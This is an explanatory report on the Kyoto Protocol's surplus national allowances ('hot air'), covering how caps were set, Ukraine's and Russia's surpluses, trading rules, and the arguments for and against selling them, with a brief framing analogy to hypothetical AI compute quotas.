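# Kyoto Protocol "hot air": the sale of surplus national allowances, and what it suggests for tradable AI compute quotas

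## Kyoto's national allowances and the origin of the surplus

"Hot air" is critics' name for the spare emission allowances that Russia, Ukraine and other former communist states received under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that capped industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. Negotiators set each country's cap relative to its emissions in a past year, usually 1990. Industry across the old Soviet bloc collapsed soon after that date, so these states had allowances for far more than they would emit, and the treaty let them sell the surplus to countries struggling to meet their own caps. Governments and environmental groups argued for years over whether such sales should go ahead. A similar argument could arise over artificial intelligence if states ever agreed to give each country a tradable quota of computing power, since some would probably get more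 than they could use. No such quota system exists, so this report uses Kyoto as its example.

### How the caps worked

Governments adopted the Protocol in Kyoto on 11 December 1997 as an addition to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a 1992 treaty. The Protocol capped emissions only for industrialised countries, including the ex-communist "economies in transition" (United Nations, 1997). It covers six gases. Emissions of each are converted into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming, so a country's total can be given as one figure in tonnes of CO2-equivalent.

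Annex B of the treaty gives each listed country a percentage. The European Community and most of its members have 92, the United States 93, and Japan and Canada 94. Russia and Ukraine have 100. A few countries were allowed to increase their emissions, with Norway at 101, Australia at 108 and Iceland at 110. The stated aim was to bring the industrialised countries' combined emissions at least 5 per cent below 1990 levels.

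The percentage feeds a short formula for the assigned amount, the total emissions a state could have over the whole commitment period:

assigned amount = base-year emissions × Annex B percentage × 5

A country's allowance for 2008 to 2012 was its base-year emissions multiplied by its percentage target and then by five, the number of years in the period. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in its base year and had a target of 92 per cent could emit 460 million tonnes over the period, divided among the years however it liked. Countries could use 1995 as the base year for the three fluorinated gases, and a group of countries could pool their caps and divide the total among themselves.

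In 2005 the parties adopted detailed accounting rules, published by the UNFCCC, that made the assigned amount something a state could sell. Each state issued itself assigned amount units (AAUs), one for every tonne it could emit. Each AAU had its own serial number and was recorded in an electronic national registry. According to the UNFCCC's *Registry Systems under the Kyoto Protocol*, 38 governments set up such registries. The UNFCCC secretariat ran a central transaction log that checked every transfer between them.

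To prove compliance, a state had to move units into a "retirement account" after the period ended, at least one for every tonne it had emitted. They could be its own AAUs, AAUs it had bought, or credits from approved emission-cutting projects. Reviewers then compared the units in the account with the state's emissions. A state that stayed under its cap could therefore still fail to comply if it did not retire enough units, as Ukraine later did.

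### Why some states had too many

A country whose emissions had already halved since 1990 could double them and still meet a target of 100 per cent of its 1990 level, even though that target sounds like a freeze.

The surplus came mainly from the choice of base year. Aldrich and Koerner (2012) point out in *Unveiling Assigned Amount Unit (AAU) Trades* that 1990 was a year of heavy industrial output in Russia and parts of Eastern Europe, just before the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. The treaty also let economies in transition use an earlier base year if the other parties agreed. The Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian research group, lists 1988 for Poland, 1989 for Romania and 1985–87 for Hungary. An earlier base year gave a larger allowance to any country whose output was already falling by 1990. These three states had to accept targets below 100 percent of base-year emissions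 (94 for Poland and Hungary, 92 for Romania), which offset a little of the gain, while Russia and Ukraine were allowed the full 100 percent.

According to Aldrich and Koerner, Russian officials and foreign negotiators both understood that Russia would end up with a surplus, and the choice of base year influenced Russia's later decision to ratify. But the economist Michael Grubb's account suggests that few people expected a surplus this large. He writes in *The Kyoto-Marrakech System* that in the first two or three years after Kyoto, most economists expected emissions in the transition countries to rise sharply once their economies recovered. When the economies began to recover, emissions mostly stayed flat because the growth came with better energy efficiency. The two accounts are consistent if negotiators foresaw a surplus but thought that growth would use up much of it.

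"Hot air" means allowances above what a state would have emitted without a cap (its "business as usual"), so the state can sell them without reducing its emissions. The National Ecological Centre of Ukraine, an environmental group, describes them as quotas a state acquired "without real climate protection efforts". Allowances freed by the efficiency gains that Grubb describes also count as hot air if those gains would have come without the treaty. An AAU that a state freed by a deliberate climate policy does not count, even though it looks identical in the registry. A state's surplus could therefore be larger than its hot air, but for the former Soviet states the two were probably nearly the same, since most of the fall in emissions came before there was any cap to respond to.

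### Ukraine in numbers

Ukraine is the easiest case to follow, because outside experts checked its sums and published them. They visited Kyiv in April 2007, and UNFCCC's *Report of the review of the initial report of Ukraine* (2007) sets out what they settled on. Emissions in 1990 came to 920.8 million tonnes, slightly less than Ukraine had first claimed. With a target of 100 per cent the formula gives

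920.8 million × 100% × 5 = 4,604 million tonnes

or about 921 million AAUs for each year of the period.

Emissions had fallen to 520 million tonnes by 1995. They were 394 million in 2000 and 412 million in 2004, 55 per cent below the base year. Nearly four fifths of that fall had happened by 1995, two years before the Kyoto conference. Agricultural emissions fell by 70 per cent, energy emissions by 59 per cent and industrial process emissions by 29 per cent; only waste emissions rose. This looks much more like the result of economic decline than of climate policy, and the National Ecological Centre also blames the recession of the 1990s.

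The first year that counted under the cap was 2008. Ukraine reported 427.8 million tonnes, and UNFCCC's *Report of the individual review of the annual submission of Ukraine* (2011) raised this to 428.9 million after the reviewers added their own estimates for some fluorinated gases that Ukraine had left out. That is just under 47 per cent of the yearly allowance. In a single year Ukraine had about 492 million AAUs it didn't need. (It had by then also recalculated its 1990 emissions, upwards to 928 million tonnes, but this made no difference, since the rules froze an assigned amount once the secretariat had recorded it.)

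Emissions were lower still in later years. Over the whole period Ukraine emitted 1,999 million tonnes, or 43 per cent of its allowance. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine uses 43% of green house gas emission quota in 2008-2012* gives the same share. Subtracting these emissions from the allowance leaves a surplus of about 2.6 billion AAUs.

Yet in 2016 the reviewers found Ukraine in breach. Its registry had been offline from the central log since August 2015, and the country had retired no units. UNFCCC's *Report on the individual review of the report upon expiration* (2016) therefore puts Ukraine's emissions 1,999,434,250 tonnes above the units in its retirement account, which was everything it had emitted in five years. The treaty's Compliance Committee later dropped the matter, according to the Ukrainian energy site UA-Energy. The breach was a matter of bookkeeping, but it shows that compliance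 depended on retiring units as well as on the emission figure.

Forecasts of Ukraine's surplus had varied widely. The World Bank's *Options for Designing a Green Investment Scheme under the Kyoto Protocol* (2006) cites an estimate of 2.2 billion AAUs from Ukraine's economy ministry, but uses a "conservative" 1.5 billion for its own planning. The National Ecological Centre used 2008 emissions to estimate 2.73 billion. The lowest forecast was the least accurate. If it was set low only to allow for economic growth, it implies average emissions of about 620 million tonnes a year, about 50% more than in 2004, and emissions did not rise anywhere near that much.

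### The size of the whole surplus

Aldrich and Koerner report estimates of roughly 8 to 13 billion AAUs for all the surplus states together. They put worldwide demand for Kyoto units at 3.7 billion tonnes, less than half of even the lowest estimate.

Grubb's earlier scenarios help to explain the large gap of 5 billion between the low and high figures. He worked in tonnes of carbon per year. The amounts below, in billions of tonnes, are his figures multiplied by 44/12 to convert carbon to CO2 and by five to cover the five-year period.

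| Seller | Low-surplus scenario | High-surplus scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Ukraine | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Ten countries about to join the EU | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Other transition economies | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Total, carbon dioxide only | 4.4 | 7.2 |

Different growth assumptions account for almost all of the difference between the columns. In the low scenario, emissions rise by 20 to 25 per cent between 2000 and 2010. In the high scenario, they rise by 5 per cent in the accession countries and not at all elsewhere. Russia is the largest seller in both scenarios, with 44 to 50 per cent of the total, so the estimate depends most on the forecast for the Russian economy.

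The size of the forecast surplus also depends on which gases and allowances are counted. The table leaves out methane and the other gases, as well as the extra allowances for managed forests that governments agreed at Marrakesh in 2001. Adding Grubb's figures for both raises the totals to about 5.6 and 9.4 billion, which brings the higher one into the range that Aldrich and Koerner report.

The underlying data were also unreliable. Grubb's figure for Ukraine's industrial carbon dioxide emissions in 2000 works out at 383 million tonnes, while the inventory that UNFCCC reviewers accepted in 2007 gives 295 million tonnes for all carbon dioxide emissions that year. Over five years, the difference amounts to more than 400 million AAUs.

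Grubb's headline estimate of 500 to 2,500 million tonnes of carbon, or 1.8 to 9.2 billion tonnes of CO2, is the surplus left after buyers have taken what they need, so it is not comparable with estimates of the total surplus. This net figure depended heavily on the United States, which was about 1.1 billion tonnes of CO2 a year over its allowance in 2000 and would have been by far the biggest buyer. It pulled out of the treaty in 2001. Before that, the West's shortfall and the East's surplus had roughly cancelled out. By Grubb's reckoning, the industrialised countries as a group were already below their joint Kyoto cap in 1998, with all the spare allowances in the East.

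Ukraine's 2.6 billion, which includes all the gases, is some reason to favour the larger estimates of the gross surplus, but Ukraine is only one country, and Russia accounted for more of the surplus.

### The rules for selling

Article 17 of the Protocol allowed countries with caps to trade allowances. A sale moved units from the seller's assigned amount to the buyer's, so the total number of AAUs stayed the same. A country could instead ask to keep its unused allowance for a later period.

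To trade allowances, a state needed a recorded assigned amount, a working registry, a national system for estimating emissions and an up-to-date inventory. Ukraine could not trade for several months in 2011 because of irregularities in its emissions reporting, according to Carbon Pulse's *Ukraine in non-compliance with Kyoto Protocol*.

Article 17 also limits buyers. Any trading "shall be supplemental to domestic actions", meaning that a rich country should not meet its target only by buying allowances. The treaty does not give a numerical limit. Aldrich and Koerner still expected the clause to keep part of the surplus off the market before 2012, but it is hard to see how it could have done so when no buyer could know how much was too much.

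A third rule did come with a number. Sellers might be tempted to sell allowances they would need themselves and then miss their own targets, so every state had to keep a "commitment period reserve" in its registry. The reserve was the lower of two amounts:

- 90 per cent of the state's assigned amount
- five times the emissions in its most recently reviewed inventory

A country emitting close to or above its cap had to hold back 90 per cent of its allowance, the lower of the two possible reserves, so it could sell at most a tenth unless it bought other units to fill the gap. For Ukraine, 90 per cent would have been 4.14 billion units. Five times its 2004 emissions was only 2.06 billion, so that was its reserve in 2007, which left about 2.54 billion AAUs free for sale. Because the reserve fell with actual emissions, it stopped countries from selling units they needed but left almost all of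 the hot air untouched. That is presumably what a rule against overselling ought to do, but it did not limit the surplus.

The last rule came from the European Union, not Kyoto. The EU Emissions Trading System, a separate market that began in 2005, requires power stations and factories to hand in a permit for each tonne they emit. Companies could not use AAUs for this, although EU governments could still use them towards their national Kyoto targets. This excluded what would have been the largest group of private buyers, so Ukraine and the other sellers had to look mainly to governments for buyers.

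## The case against selling surplus allowances

Critics' main objection was that buying hot air let a rich country avoid cutting its emissions without any other country making the cut instead. Defenders could answer that no country had broken its cap. Both were right about the facts, because a country's legal cap can be far above its actual emissions.

### A two-country example

Suppose two countries have 100 allowances each. The seller's economy has collapsed and it emits only 60. The buyer would emit 120 without a cap.

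| | Seller emits | Buyer emits | Total | Legal cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 60 | 100 | 160 | 200 |
| Buyer purchases 20 allowances | 60 | 120 | 180 | 200 |

Without trade, the buyer has to cut its emissions by 20. If it buys 20 allowances instead, it cuts nothing, and the two countries emit 180, the same as with no treaty. That is within the cap of 200, and the seller still has 20 allowances left.

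Ordinary emissions trading doesn't have this effect. If the seller needed all 100 of its allowances, it would have to cut its own emissions to 80 before it could sell 20, and the total would be 200 with or without the sale. Trade would only move the cut to where it was cheaper. When the seller has hot air, the buyer avoids a cut and the seller doesn't make one in its place.

Woerdman (2005), in *Hot Air Trading under the Kyoto Protocol*, separates two meanings of "effective". A treaty is formally effective if total emissions stay within the official target. It is what he calls ethically effective if countries also refrain from legal trades that would raise emissions. He concludes that hot air is an environmental problem only in the ethical sense. This is a fair account of the law, but "ethical" is an odd word for the second meaning, since the extra 20 tonnes in the example are real emissions.

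### Who objected

In 1999 the European Union proposed to quantify the treaty's "supplemental" clause by capping countries' use of trading and project credits. According to Woerdman, hot air was the reason for the cap that official EU documents gave most often between 1997 and 2000. When he interviewed EU officials, most put fairness first and hot air second. They did not want industrialised countries to "buy their way out". That concern applies equally to buying genuine reductions, so it is an objection to trading in general. Forty per cent of the officials personally disagreed with the proposal. The EU dropped it after the United States left the treaty.

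Environmental groups kept up the argument for longer. Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, listed surplus AAUs as one of four "loopholes" through which rich countries could comply without cutting their domestic emissions. Climate Action Network Europe published a 2009 study by the market analysts Point Carbon. According to Aldrich and Koerner, the study found that the surplus could cover all the cuts then under discussion up to 2020 and still leave 6.9 billion AAUs. Carbon Market Watch (2012) put the surplus at 13.2 billion AAUs, almost three times the EU's annual emissions. It warned that if countries could use the surplus without restriction, emissions might not fall below business as usual by 2020, even if Russia's share were left out.

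Small island states were among more than 100 countries calling for global warming to be limited to 1.5°C, according to a briefing by the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED, 2010). Their demand was not about AAU sales, but any extra emissions would make the limit harder to meet.

### What the surplus could do to the 2020 pledges

By 2009 the dispute was mostly about what would happen after 2012. Governments were making new pledges for 2020 around the Copenhagen climate conference that December. Kyoto put no limit on carrying over allowances, so buyers could meet part of a 2020 target with allowances left over from 2008 to 2012.

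In *Too hot to handle?*, den Elzen, Roelfsema and Slingerland (2009) of the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (PBL) put the surplus at 13 billion tonnes. Russia accounted for 7.2 billion, Ukraine and Belarus for 3.1 billion and central Europe for 2.8 billion. The estimate included the effect of the financial crisis, which had enlarged the surplus by lowering emissions. The researchers assumed that countries would use up the surplus evenly over ten years, at 1.3 billion tonnes a year, or about 6 per cent of the industrialised countries' 1990 emissions. On that assumption, pledges that looked like a cut of 11 to 19 per cent would require only 5 to 13 per cent.

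The European Commission's *International climate policy post-Copenhagen* (2010) gives similar numbers. It puts the pledged cuts at 13 to 18 per cent and the effect of unlimited carry-over at about 6.8 per cent of 1990 levels, which leaves a cut of 6 to 11 per cent. Aldrich and Koerner give the same range and cite *Dealing with surplus emissions in the climate negotiations after Copenhagen* (den Elzen, Roelfsema and Slingerland, 2010).

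Critics compared these figures with a cut of 25 to 40 per cent, a range from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. *Reductions of greenhouse gas emissions in Annex I and non-Annex I countries* (den Elzen and Höhne, 2008) explains that industrialised countries as a group would need to make this cut by 2020 to stabilise greenhouse gases at 450 parts per million of CO2-equivalent. For 550 parts per million, the range was 10 to 30 per cent. The pledges fell short of 25 per cent even without the surplus, so hot air would have widened the gap.

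The estimates depend heavily on when countries use the surplus. PBL's *Climate Policy after Kyoto* (2011) assumed that they would use it over eight years and save most of it for the end. Use in 2020 would then be twice the average rate, or about 3 billion tonnes, enough to take 15 percentage points off the pledges. The table compares the three estimates, with every figure relative to 1990. The last entries for the Commission and PBL are calculated by subtraction.

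| Estimate | Pledged cut by 2020 | Taken off by the surplus | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| den Elzen and colleagues, 2009 | 11–19% | about 6 points | 5–13% cut |
| European Commission, 2010 | 13–18% | 6.8 points | 6–11% cut |
| PBL, 2011 | 12–18% | 15 points | between a 3% rise and a 3% cut |

*Analysis of the Copenhagen Accord pledges and its global climatic impacts* (Rogelj, Chen and colleagues, 2010) estimates the surplus at 12 billion tonnes, including 1 billion from forestry credits that would free up AAUs. In its pessimistic case, countries keep only their weaker pledges, use the carried-over surplus at a rising rate and claim generous credits for land use. This puts developed countries' allowances in 2020 at 6.5 per cent above 1990 levels. In its optimistic case, countries keep their stronger pledges and refuse to buy carried-over AAUs, which puts allowances 15.7 per cent below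 1990 levels. The surplus accounts for only part of that difference, and the two cases do not isolate its effect. Global emissions in the pessimistic case are almost the same as under the policies already in place before Copenhagen, which gives some support to Carbon Market Watch's warning.

The figure of 15 points is best read as an upper limit, because subtracting the whole surplus from the pledges assumes that countries would use every allowance. In the two-country example, that would mean counting all 40 of the seller's spare allowances when the buyer wants only 20. PBL itself expected supply to exceed demand, with most of the surplus carried over again. EU law did not let member states use the surplus towards their 20 per cent target, and Japan and Canada, two of the other likely buyers, had said they would not take on new Kyoto commitments.

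Den Elzen and colleagues also modelled the 2020 carbon market under the stronger pledges. Cancelling the Kyoto surplus raised the cut from 13 to 19 per cent, and this six-point difference is more believable. With the surplus on the market, the carbon price was still $5 a tonne, which suggests that buyers had a use for the surplus. But the model covered all industrialised countries, including the United States, which was outside Kyoto and would have needed a new agreement before it could use AAUs.

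Carbon Market Watch claims in its briefing that full carry-over could eliminate the chance of keeping warming below 2°C. The surplus is too small to do that directly. Twelve billion tonnes is less than half a per cent of the roughly 2,700 billion tonnes of global emissions that Rogelj and colleagues projected between 2000 and 2050. When they assumed that emissions would grow as expected after 2020, median warming was 3.3°C in their pessimistic case and 3.2°C in their optimistic case. The claim makes more sense as a political argument. If countries did little before 2020, they would have to cut emissions very fast afterwards, and Rogelj and colleagues doubted that they could.

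### Would the surplus otherwise have stayed unused?

The two-country example implicitly assumes that if the seller doesn't sell its spare allowances, nobody ever uses them. Carry-over makes this doubtful. Suppose a second period has tighter caps, 60 for the seller and 80 for the buyer, and both countries' business-as-usual emissions stay the same. The buyer then needs 40 extra allowances to avoid cutting emissions.

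| | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales allowed in both periods | 180 | 160 | 340 |
| Sales banned in the first period only | 160 | 180 | 340 |

Banning sales in the first period delays the extra emissions but doesn't prevent them. If the seller sells 20 of its 40 allowances in the first period, it has 20 left for the second, and the buyer has to cut by 20 then. If it can't sell in the first period, it carries over all 40, and the buyer cuts nothing in the second.

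A first-period ban on selling surplus allowances does lower total emissions if the surplus never runs out. If the second period's caps are as loose as the first's, the seller gets another 40 spare allowances and can meet the buyer's demand without using the ones left over from the first period. Total emissions fall from 360 to 340 because the allowances blocked by the ban are never needed.

Kyoto looked more like the second situation. The surplus was at least twice as large as worldwide demand for Kyoto units, and Rogelj and colleagues expected the new pledges to create another 2 to 12 billion surplus AAUs after 2012. An AAU that nobody bought by 2012 might well have gone unused for good, even if governments had not restricted carry-over at Doha that year. So the critics' assumption was reasonable. But the glut also left most of the surplus without a likely buyer, so most of it was never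 going to raise emissions, and a headline figure of 13 billion tonnes exaggerates the harm.

Governments could also have offset the surplus by setting tighter targets. Den Elzen and colleagues calculated that a joint target of 30 per cent would produce a real cut of 25 per cent once countries had used their old AAUs. They thought this option was the best for the climate but the least likely to happen.

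### Cheap allowances and real reductions

Critics also argued that cheap AAUs would displace real reductions. A government that buys AAUs has less need for credits from emission-cutting projects, such as those in developing countries under Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism. Aldrich and Koerner describe how this could affect even the EU's separate market, which excluded AAUs but accepted project credits. If governments stopped buying the credits, their price would fall, companies would buy them instead of EU permits, and the permit price would fall too.

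In a model run by den Elzen and colleagues, the carbon price in 2020 is $5 a tonne if all old and new hot air is on the market and $24 if all of it is cancelled. With cancellation, developing countries gain $9 billion a year instead of losing $6 billion. Russia and Ukraine (counted together with Belarus) earn about the same either way, $11 billion with the hot air and $12 billion without. If they couldn't sell hot air, they would earn far more from real projects at home, which would yield 0.5 billion tonnes of credits instead of 0.3 billion. They do best, at $19 billion, if the Kyoto surplus is cancelled and they sell only the new surplus.

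These projections come from a single model, but the mechanism is simple and probably right. The argument is mostly the two-country objection measured in prices, though. Surplus allowances lower the price because they allow more emissions, so critics who count both the extra emissions and the lost projects are partly counting the same harm twice. Both objections hold only if the surplus would otherwise go unused. If sellers were instead saving it for later, it would displace later projects.

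### Paying for collapse

Critics also thought it unfair that a country whose industry had collapsed could earn as much per tonne as one that had cut emissions through policy. This objection doesn't depend on what would otherwise have happened to the surplus.

Another objection is practical. The surplus from the collapse could remove the reward for later cuts in emissions. A carbon price gives Russia and Ukraine a reason to cut only if they can sell the AAU that each saved tonne frees. A state that already has more AAUs than it can sell gains nothing from freeing one more.

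### Bargaining for loose targets

If states can sell what they don't use, they have a reason to ask for more than they need. Woerdman took this seriously enough to call it "probably naïve" to expect hot air to be a one-off. Buyers may not object either, because a generous target for a new participant means cheaper allowances for them. He expected developing countries to face the same temptation if they ever took on caps, and notes that people had already named the result "tropical air". (Trading can also make countries accept tighter targets, because it makes them cheaper to meet, and defenders of hot air relied heavily on this.)

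The pledges for 2020 fit the prediction. Ukraine offered a 20 per cent cut from 1990, a target that the European Commission calculated was 77 per cent above the country's 2005 emissions. Russia offered a cut of 20 to 25 per cent, which put its target 18 to 25 per cent above 2005. Belarus offered a cut of 5 to 10 per cent, which put its target at least 50 per cent above 2005, and made the offer conditional on access to Kyoto's market mechanisms.

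None of this proves that they wanted the allowances in order to sell them. A government that expects its economy to recover will also ask for a high cap, and nobody in 2010 could be sure how fast these economies would grow. Den Elzen and colleagues suggested a compromise that would have helped distinguish the two motives. Russia would accept a stricter target and receive a reserve of allowances that it could use if its emissions grew faster than expected, but could not sell. A state worried only about growth would have little reason to refuse. The incentive to bargain for loose targets exists whether or not the present surplus would otherwise go unused, and it lasts as long as states are negotiating new caps and can trade the allowances.

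## The case for letting the surplus be sold

Defenders of hot air mostly accepted that states ask for generous allowances when they can sell the spare ones, but they thought this was how the treaty got its members. Woerdman attributes much of the disagreement to timing. Critics take the negotiated targets as given ("ex post") and ask how selling the surplus affects emissions. Defenders start before the targets are set ("ex ante"), when the target each country will accept still depends on how freely it expects to trade. On this view, a ban on selling hot air would also have changed the targets and might have prevented a treaty altogether.

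### Russia's deciding vote

The Protocol needed ratification by at least 55 countries, including industrialised countries that together accounted for 55 per cent of that group's 1990 emissions. Henry and Sundstrom (2007), in *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol*, put Russia's share at 17.4 per cent. After the United States withdrew in March 2001, Russia was the only other country outside the treaty with enough emissions to bring the total over the threshold. Russia ratified on 5 November 2004, and the treaty entered into force on 16 February 2005.

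So Russia had to be won over, but it is less clear that the surplus achieved this. The expected income was once enormous. In the middle of six energy scenarios in *The Kyoto Protocol Emission Allocations* (Victor, Nakicenovic and Victor, 2001), Russia and Ukraine had spare allowances for about 4.1 billion tonnes of CO2, worth $4 billion to $34 billion a year. By comparison, Russia's gas exports earned $10 billion in 1997. The three researchers doubted that countries would ratify a treaty that included such a windfall.

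By the time Russia decided, it could no longer expect most of that money. A 2004 estimate cited by Henry and Sundstrom put Russia's income from trading without American buyers at $150 million to $2 billion a year. Andrei Illarionov, President Putin's economic adviser and a vocal opponent of the treaty, argued that there would be no buyers at all, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Moves To Back Kyoto Protocol*.

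Henry and Sundstrom, who drew on fourteen interviews in Moscow and Washington, conclude that Putin ratified mainly to improve Russia's image and win trade concessions. But officials close to the talks told Bellona, an environmental group, that Russia held out while it worked out what it would earn. Both accounts could be true, since Russia could have calculated its earnings and then ratified for other reasons. However, Henry and Sundstrom's evidence is broader, and the sums were small compared with Russia's oil and gas income.

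The trade concession concerned Russia's bid to join the World Trade Organization (WTO). The European Union had insisted that Russia first raise its domestic energy prices to world levels. DW's *Fresh Bid to Secure Russian Signature to Kyoto* (2004) reported that in January 2004 the EU commissioner Günter Verheugen said one could see WTO entry and Kyoto as "a political package". On 21 May the EU dropped its demand on energy prices and backed Russia's entry, and Russia promised to move ahead with ratification, according to AFP's *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge* (2004).

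Putin denied a link, but he said that the EU "has met us halfway" and that this was bound to help, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *EU backs Russia's WTO bid*. An economist at the American group Environmental Defense told Henry and Sundstrom that his organisation had acted as go-between and suggested the exchange to the European Commission. Once Putin wanted ratification, it took a few weeks. RFE/RL's *Trading Hot Air For WTO Support* (2004) reports that the lower house voted 334 to 73 in favour that October, and the upper house 139 to 1. Neither side acknowledged a formal bargain, but it's hard to believe the two decisions were unconnected.

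The surplus probably mattered more to Russia as insurance than as income. Illarionov warned that the economy would double in size and push emissions over the cap. Economists at Environmental Defense replied that even then Russia would reach only 86 per cent of its allowed carbon emissions. They could say this only because the cap was so high. But a high cap would have been just as reassuring if Russia had been unable to sell what it didn't use. The evidence on Russia's motives is therefore a better argument for the generous allowance than for letting Russia sell the surplus.

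### Paying in allowances or in money

In *Practical Climate Change Policy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the American legal scholars Richard Stewart and Jonathan Wiener make the general case for compensating countries with allowances. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so each must expect some benefit. They argue that China and India would not tax their own emissions without compensation, and that the compensation would probably cancel the effect of the tax. A cap avoids this problem because negotiators can give a reluctant country "headroom", allowances above its current emissions, which it can use as it grows or sell. The overall cap still limits combined emissions.

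Stewart and Wiener were thinking of developing countries, and they thought Kyoto was badly designed. Still, Russia's allowance is close to what they describe. Headroom is the part of an allowance above a country's current emissions, and a fast-growing country may need all of it. Hot air is the part above business-as-usual emissions. Russia's spare allowances could be seen as headroom in 1997, and became hot air only when its emissions did not rise as expected.

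One objection to letting Russia sell its spare allowances is that rich countries could have paid it to cancel them instead. If they had paid what Russia hoped to earn from sales, Russia would have been no worse off, and the rich countries would still have had to cut their own emissions.

Western governments that gave Russia a plain grant would also have paid twice, once to Russia and once for the cuts, which is presumably why nobody offered. Defenders of the sales can add that voters would not have accepted such a grant. Victor and colleagues thought Western governments would avoid even buying allowances in bulk, because that would draw attention to the size of the transfer, and a grant would surely have drawn more. This argument is weaker because sellers had to rely mainly on governments rather than private companies as buyers, so taxpayers were going to see the expense anyway.

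Countries could also be compensated without money. Stewart and Wiener's book *Reconstructing Climate Policy* discusses "in-kind side payments", in which a country acts on climate in return for help with something else. The EU's support for Russia's bid to join the WTO looks like one of these, and it did not raise any country's cap. A month before the deal, Carnegie Endowment (2004) had pointed out that ratification would cost Russia nothing and that Kyoto gave it valuable leverage in the WTO talks.

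So Russia might well have joined for less. This can't be shown, because Russia received both the surplus and the WTO deal. It might also have demanded more on trade if it had lost the right to sell.

Paying countries in allowances may also keep them in the treaty only while the surplus lasts. Victor and colleagues expected Russia and Ukraine to leave as soon as it ran out, since staying in would then cost them money. The surplus lasted through 2012, so the first commitment period did not test this forecast.

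### What the negotiators knew

Another defence is that the negotiators knew about the surplus when they set the total, so selling it only uses up emissions that everyone had agreed to. Aldrich and Koerner note that an economist could say the treaty is working exactly as intended, because countries are meeting a joint target as cheaply as they can.

The negotiators knew about the gap. In 1997 Poland's emissions were already about 20 per cent below their 1988 level, the base for its target, according to Climate Action Network's *Will Doha Burst the Hot Air bubble?*. Russia's and Ukraine's emissions had also fallen a long way by the time the two countries insisted on 1990 as their reference year.

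They knew much less about how big the surplus would be by 2008. To show how uncertain it was, Woerdman contrasts two estimates from 1998, 165 million tonnes of carbon and up to 1,000 million. But the lower figure seems to be for one year, while the higher one covers all five years. Over five years, the estimates are about 3.0 and 3.7 billion tonnes of CO2, so they don't differ much. Both now look low, given that Ukraine alone ended up with 2.6 billion spare AAUs for all gases.

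The parties had therefore agreed to a surplus, but probably a smaller one than the one that emerged. That doesn't mean the agreement should lapse. Caps are set before future emissions are known, and Russia would not have been given extra allowances if its industry had boomed. But this defence overlooks the negotiators' requirement that trading be "supplemental" to action at home, which set some limit on how far buyers could rely on it.

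### Reductions already paid for

Sellers could also say that their emissions really had fallen, and that their people had suffered hardship in the process. Henry and Sundstrom cite an estimate that Russia's emissions fell by 30 per cent between 1990 and 2000. Closing a steelworks helps the climate as much as building a wind farm if both cut emissions by the same amount. Woerdman reports that the economist Igor Bashmakov considered the income from hot air legitimate compensation for the reductions that came with the collapse of central planning.

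But selling the surplus reverses the reduction for which the seller is being compensated. Climate Action Network objected that the economic collapse of the 1990s could not create "inherited rights". Kyoto's targets also did not follow any principle of compensation. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania came out of the same Soviet economy as Russia and Ukraine, but they had to accept targets 8 per cent below their 1990 emissions, while Russia and Ukraine could stay at their 1990 levels.

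A narrower version of the argument is more persuasive. Capping Russia at what it emitted in the middle of a depression would have been harsh, because any recovery might then have put it in breach. But this is a reason to let Russia use its allowances as its economy grew, and has little bearing on whether it should be able to sell them to Japan.

### Whether buyers would have walked away

The defence is stronger when it concerns the buyers. Woerdman says the United States was at first willing only to hold its emissions at the 1990 level. It accepted a 7 per cent cut once the treaty included trading, with the prospect of cheap allowances from Russia and Ukraine. He also describes a model by the economist Jan-Tjeerd Boom in which the United States takes on a much looser cap if eastern Europe has no hot air to sell. The cap could be looser by more than the total volume of hot air, in which case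 banning the sales would have raised emissions.

On Grubb's figures for American emissions, loosening the American target from a 7 per cent cut to the 1990 level would have added roughly 1.7 billion tonnes of CO2 over five years, well short of the 4.1 billion that Victor and colleagues expected Russia and Ukraine to have for sale. To cancel out the hot air, the target would have had to rise to about 110 per cent of 1990 emissions. That isn't absurd, since the country was already at about 115 per cent by 2000. But the real surplus was at least twice the 4.1 billion tonnes used here, so the target would have had to be far looser to match it.

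The United States left anyway, and the EU was stuck with the trading rules it had accepted to please the Americans. Woerdman argues that the EU stopped resisting unlimited trading because Canada and Japan could now credibly threaten to leave as well. The argument is plausible for those two countries, although a threat made in a negotiation is weak evidence of what a government would do.

The claim that buyers would otherwise have missed their targets is weaker. Aldrich and Koerner expected projects in developing countries alone to supply 2.88 billion credits by 2012, against worldwide demand of 3.7 billion. On those figures, buyers could have covered more than three quarters of their needs without buying any AAUs. They would have paid more, and some might have refused, but most had another way to comply.

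### Three comparisons

Whether selling hot air helps or harms the climate depends on what would have happened without the sale. Suppose the seller has 100 allowances and emits 60, as in the earlier two-country example. The buyer also has 100 allowances, but without a cap it would now emit 160, much more than in that example. It buys all 40 spare allowances and cuts its emissions by 20, so the two countries together emit 200.

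| What would have happened without the sale | Seller emits | Buyer emits | Total | Effect of the sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same targets, no trade | 60 | 100 | 160 | 40 more |
| Looser target of 150 for the buyer, no trade | 60 | 150 | 210 | 10 less |
| No treaty | 60 | 160 | 220 | 20 less |

Critics of the sale are thinking of the first row, and defenders are thinking of the other two. The result in the second row depends on how much looser the buyer's target would have been without the sale. If that target would have been below 140, the sale does harm.

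The defence also depends on the buyer making some cuts of its own. In the earlier example the buyer made none, so a looser target could not have raised the total more than the sale did.

The American withdrawal moved Kyoto from the first kind of case towards the second. In the middle scenario of Victor and colleagues, North America, western Europe and the Pacific industrialised countries overshoot their targets by 9.9 billion tonnes of CO2. Russia and Ukraine's surplus of 4.1 billion covers about two fifths of that, so these countries still have to make large cuts. Without North America, the overshoot is only 3.1 billion. Adding back Canada's gap in 2000, as Grubb measured it, raises this to about 3.9 billion, and the surplus could cover all of it. The bargain made sense in 1997 but had become a poor one by 2004, at least for emissions in the first period.

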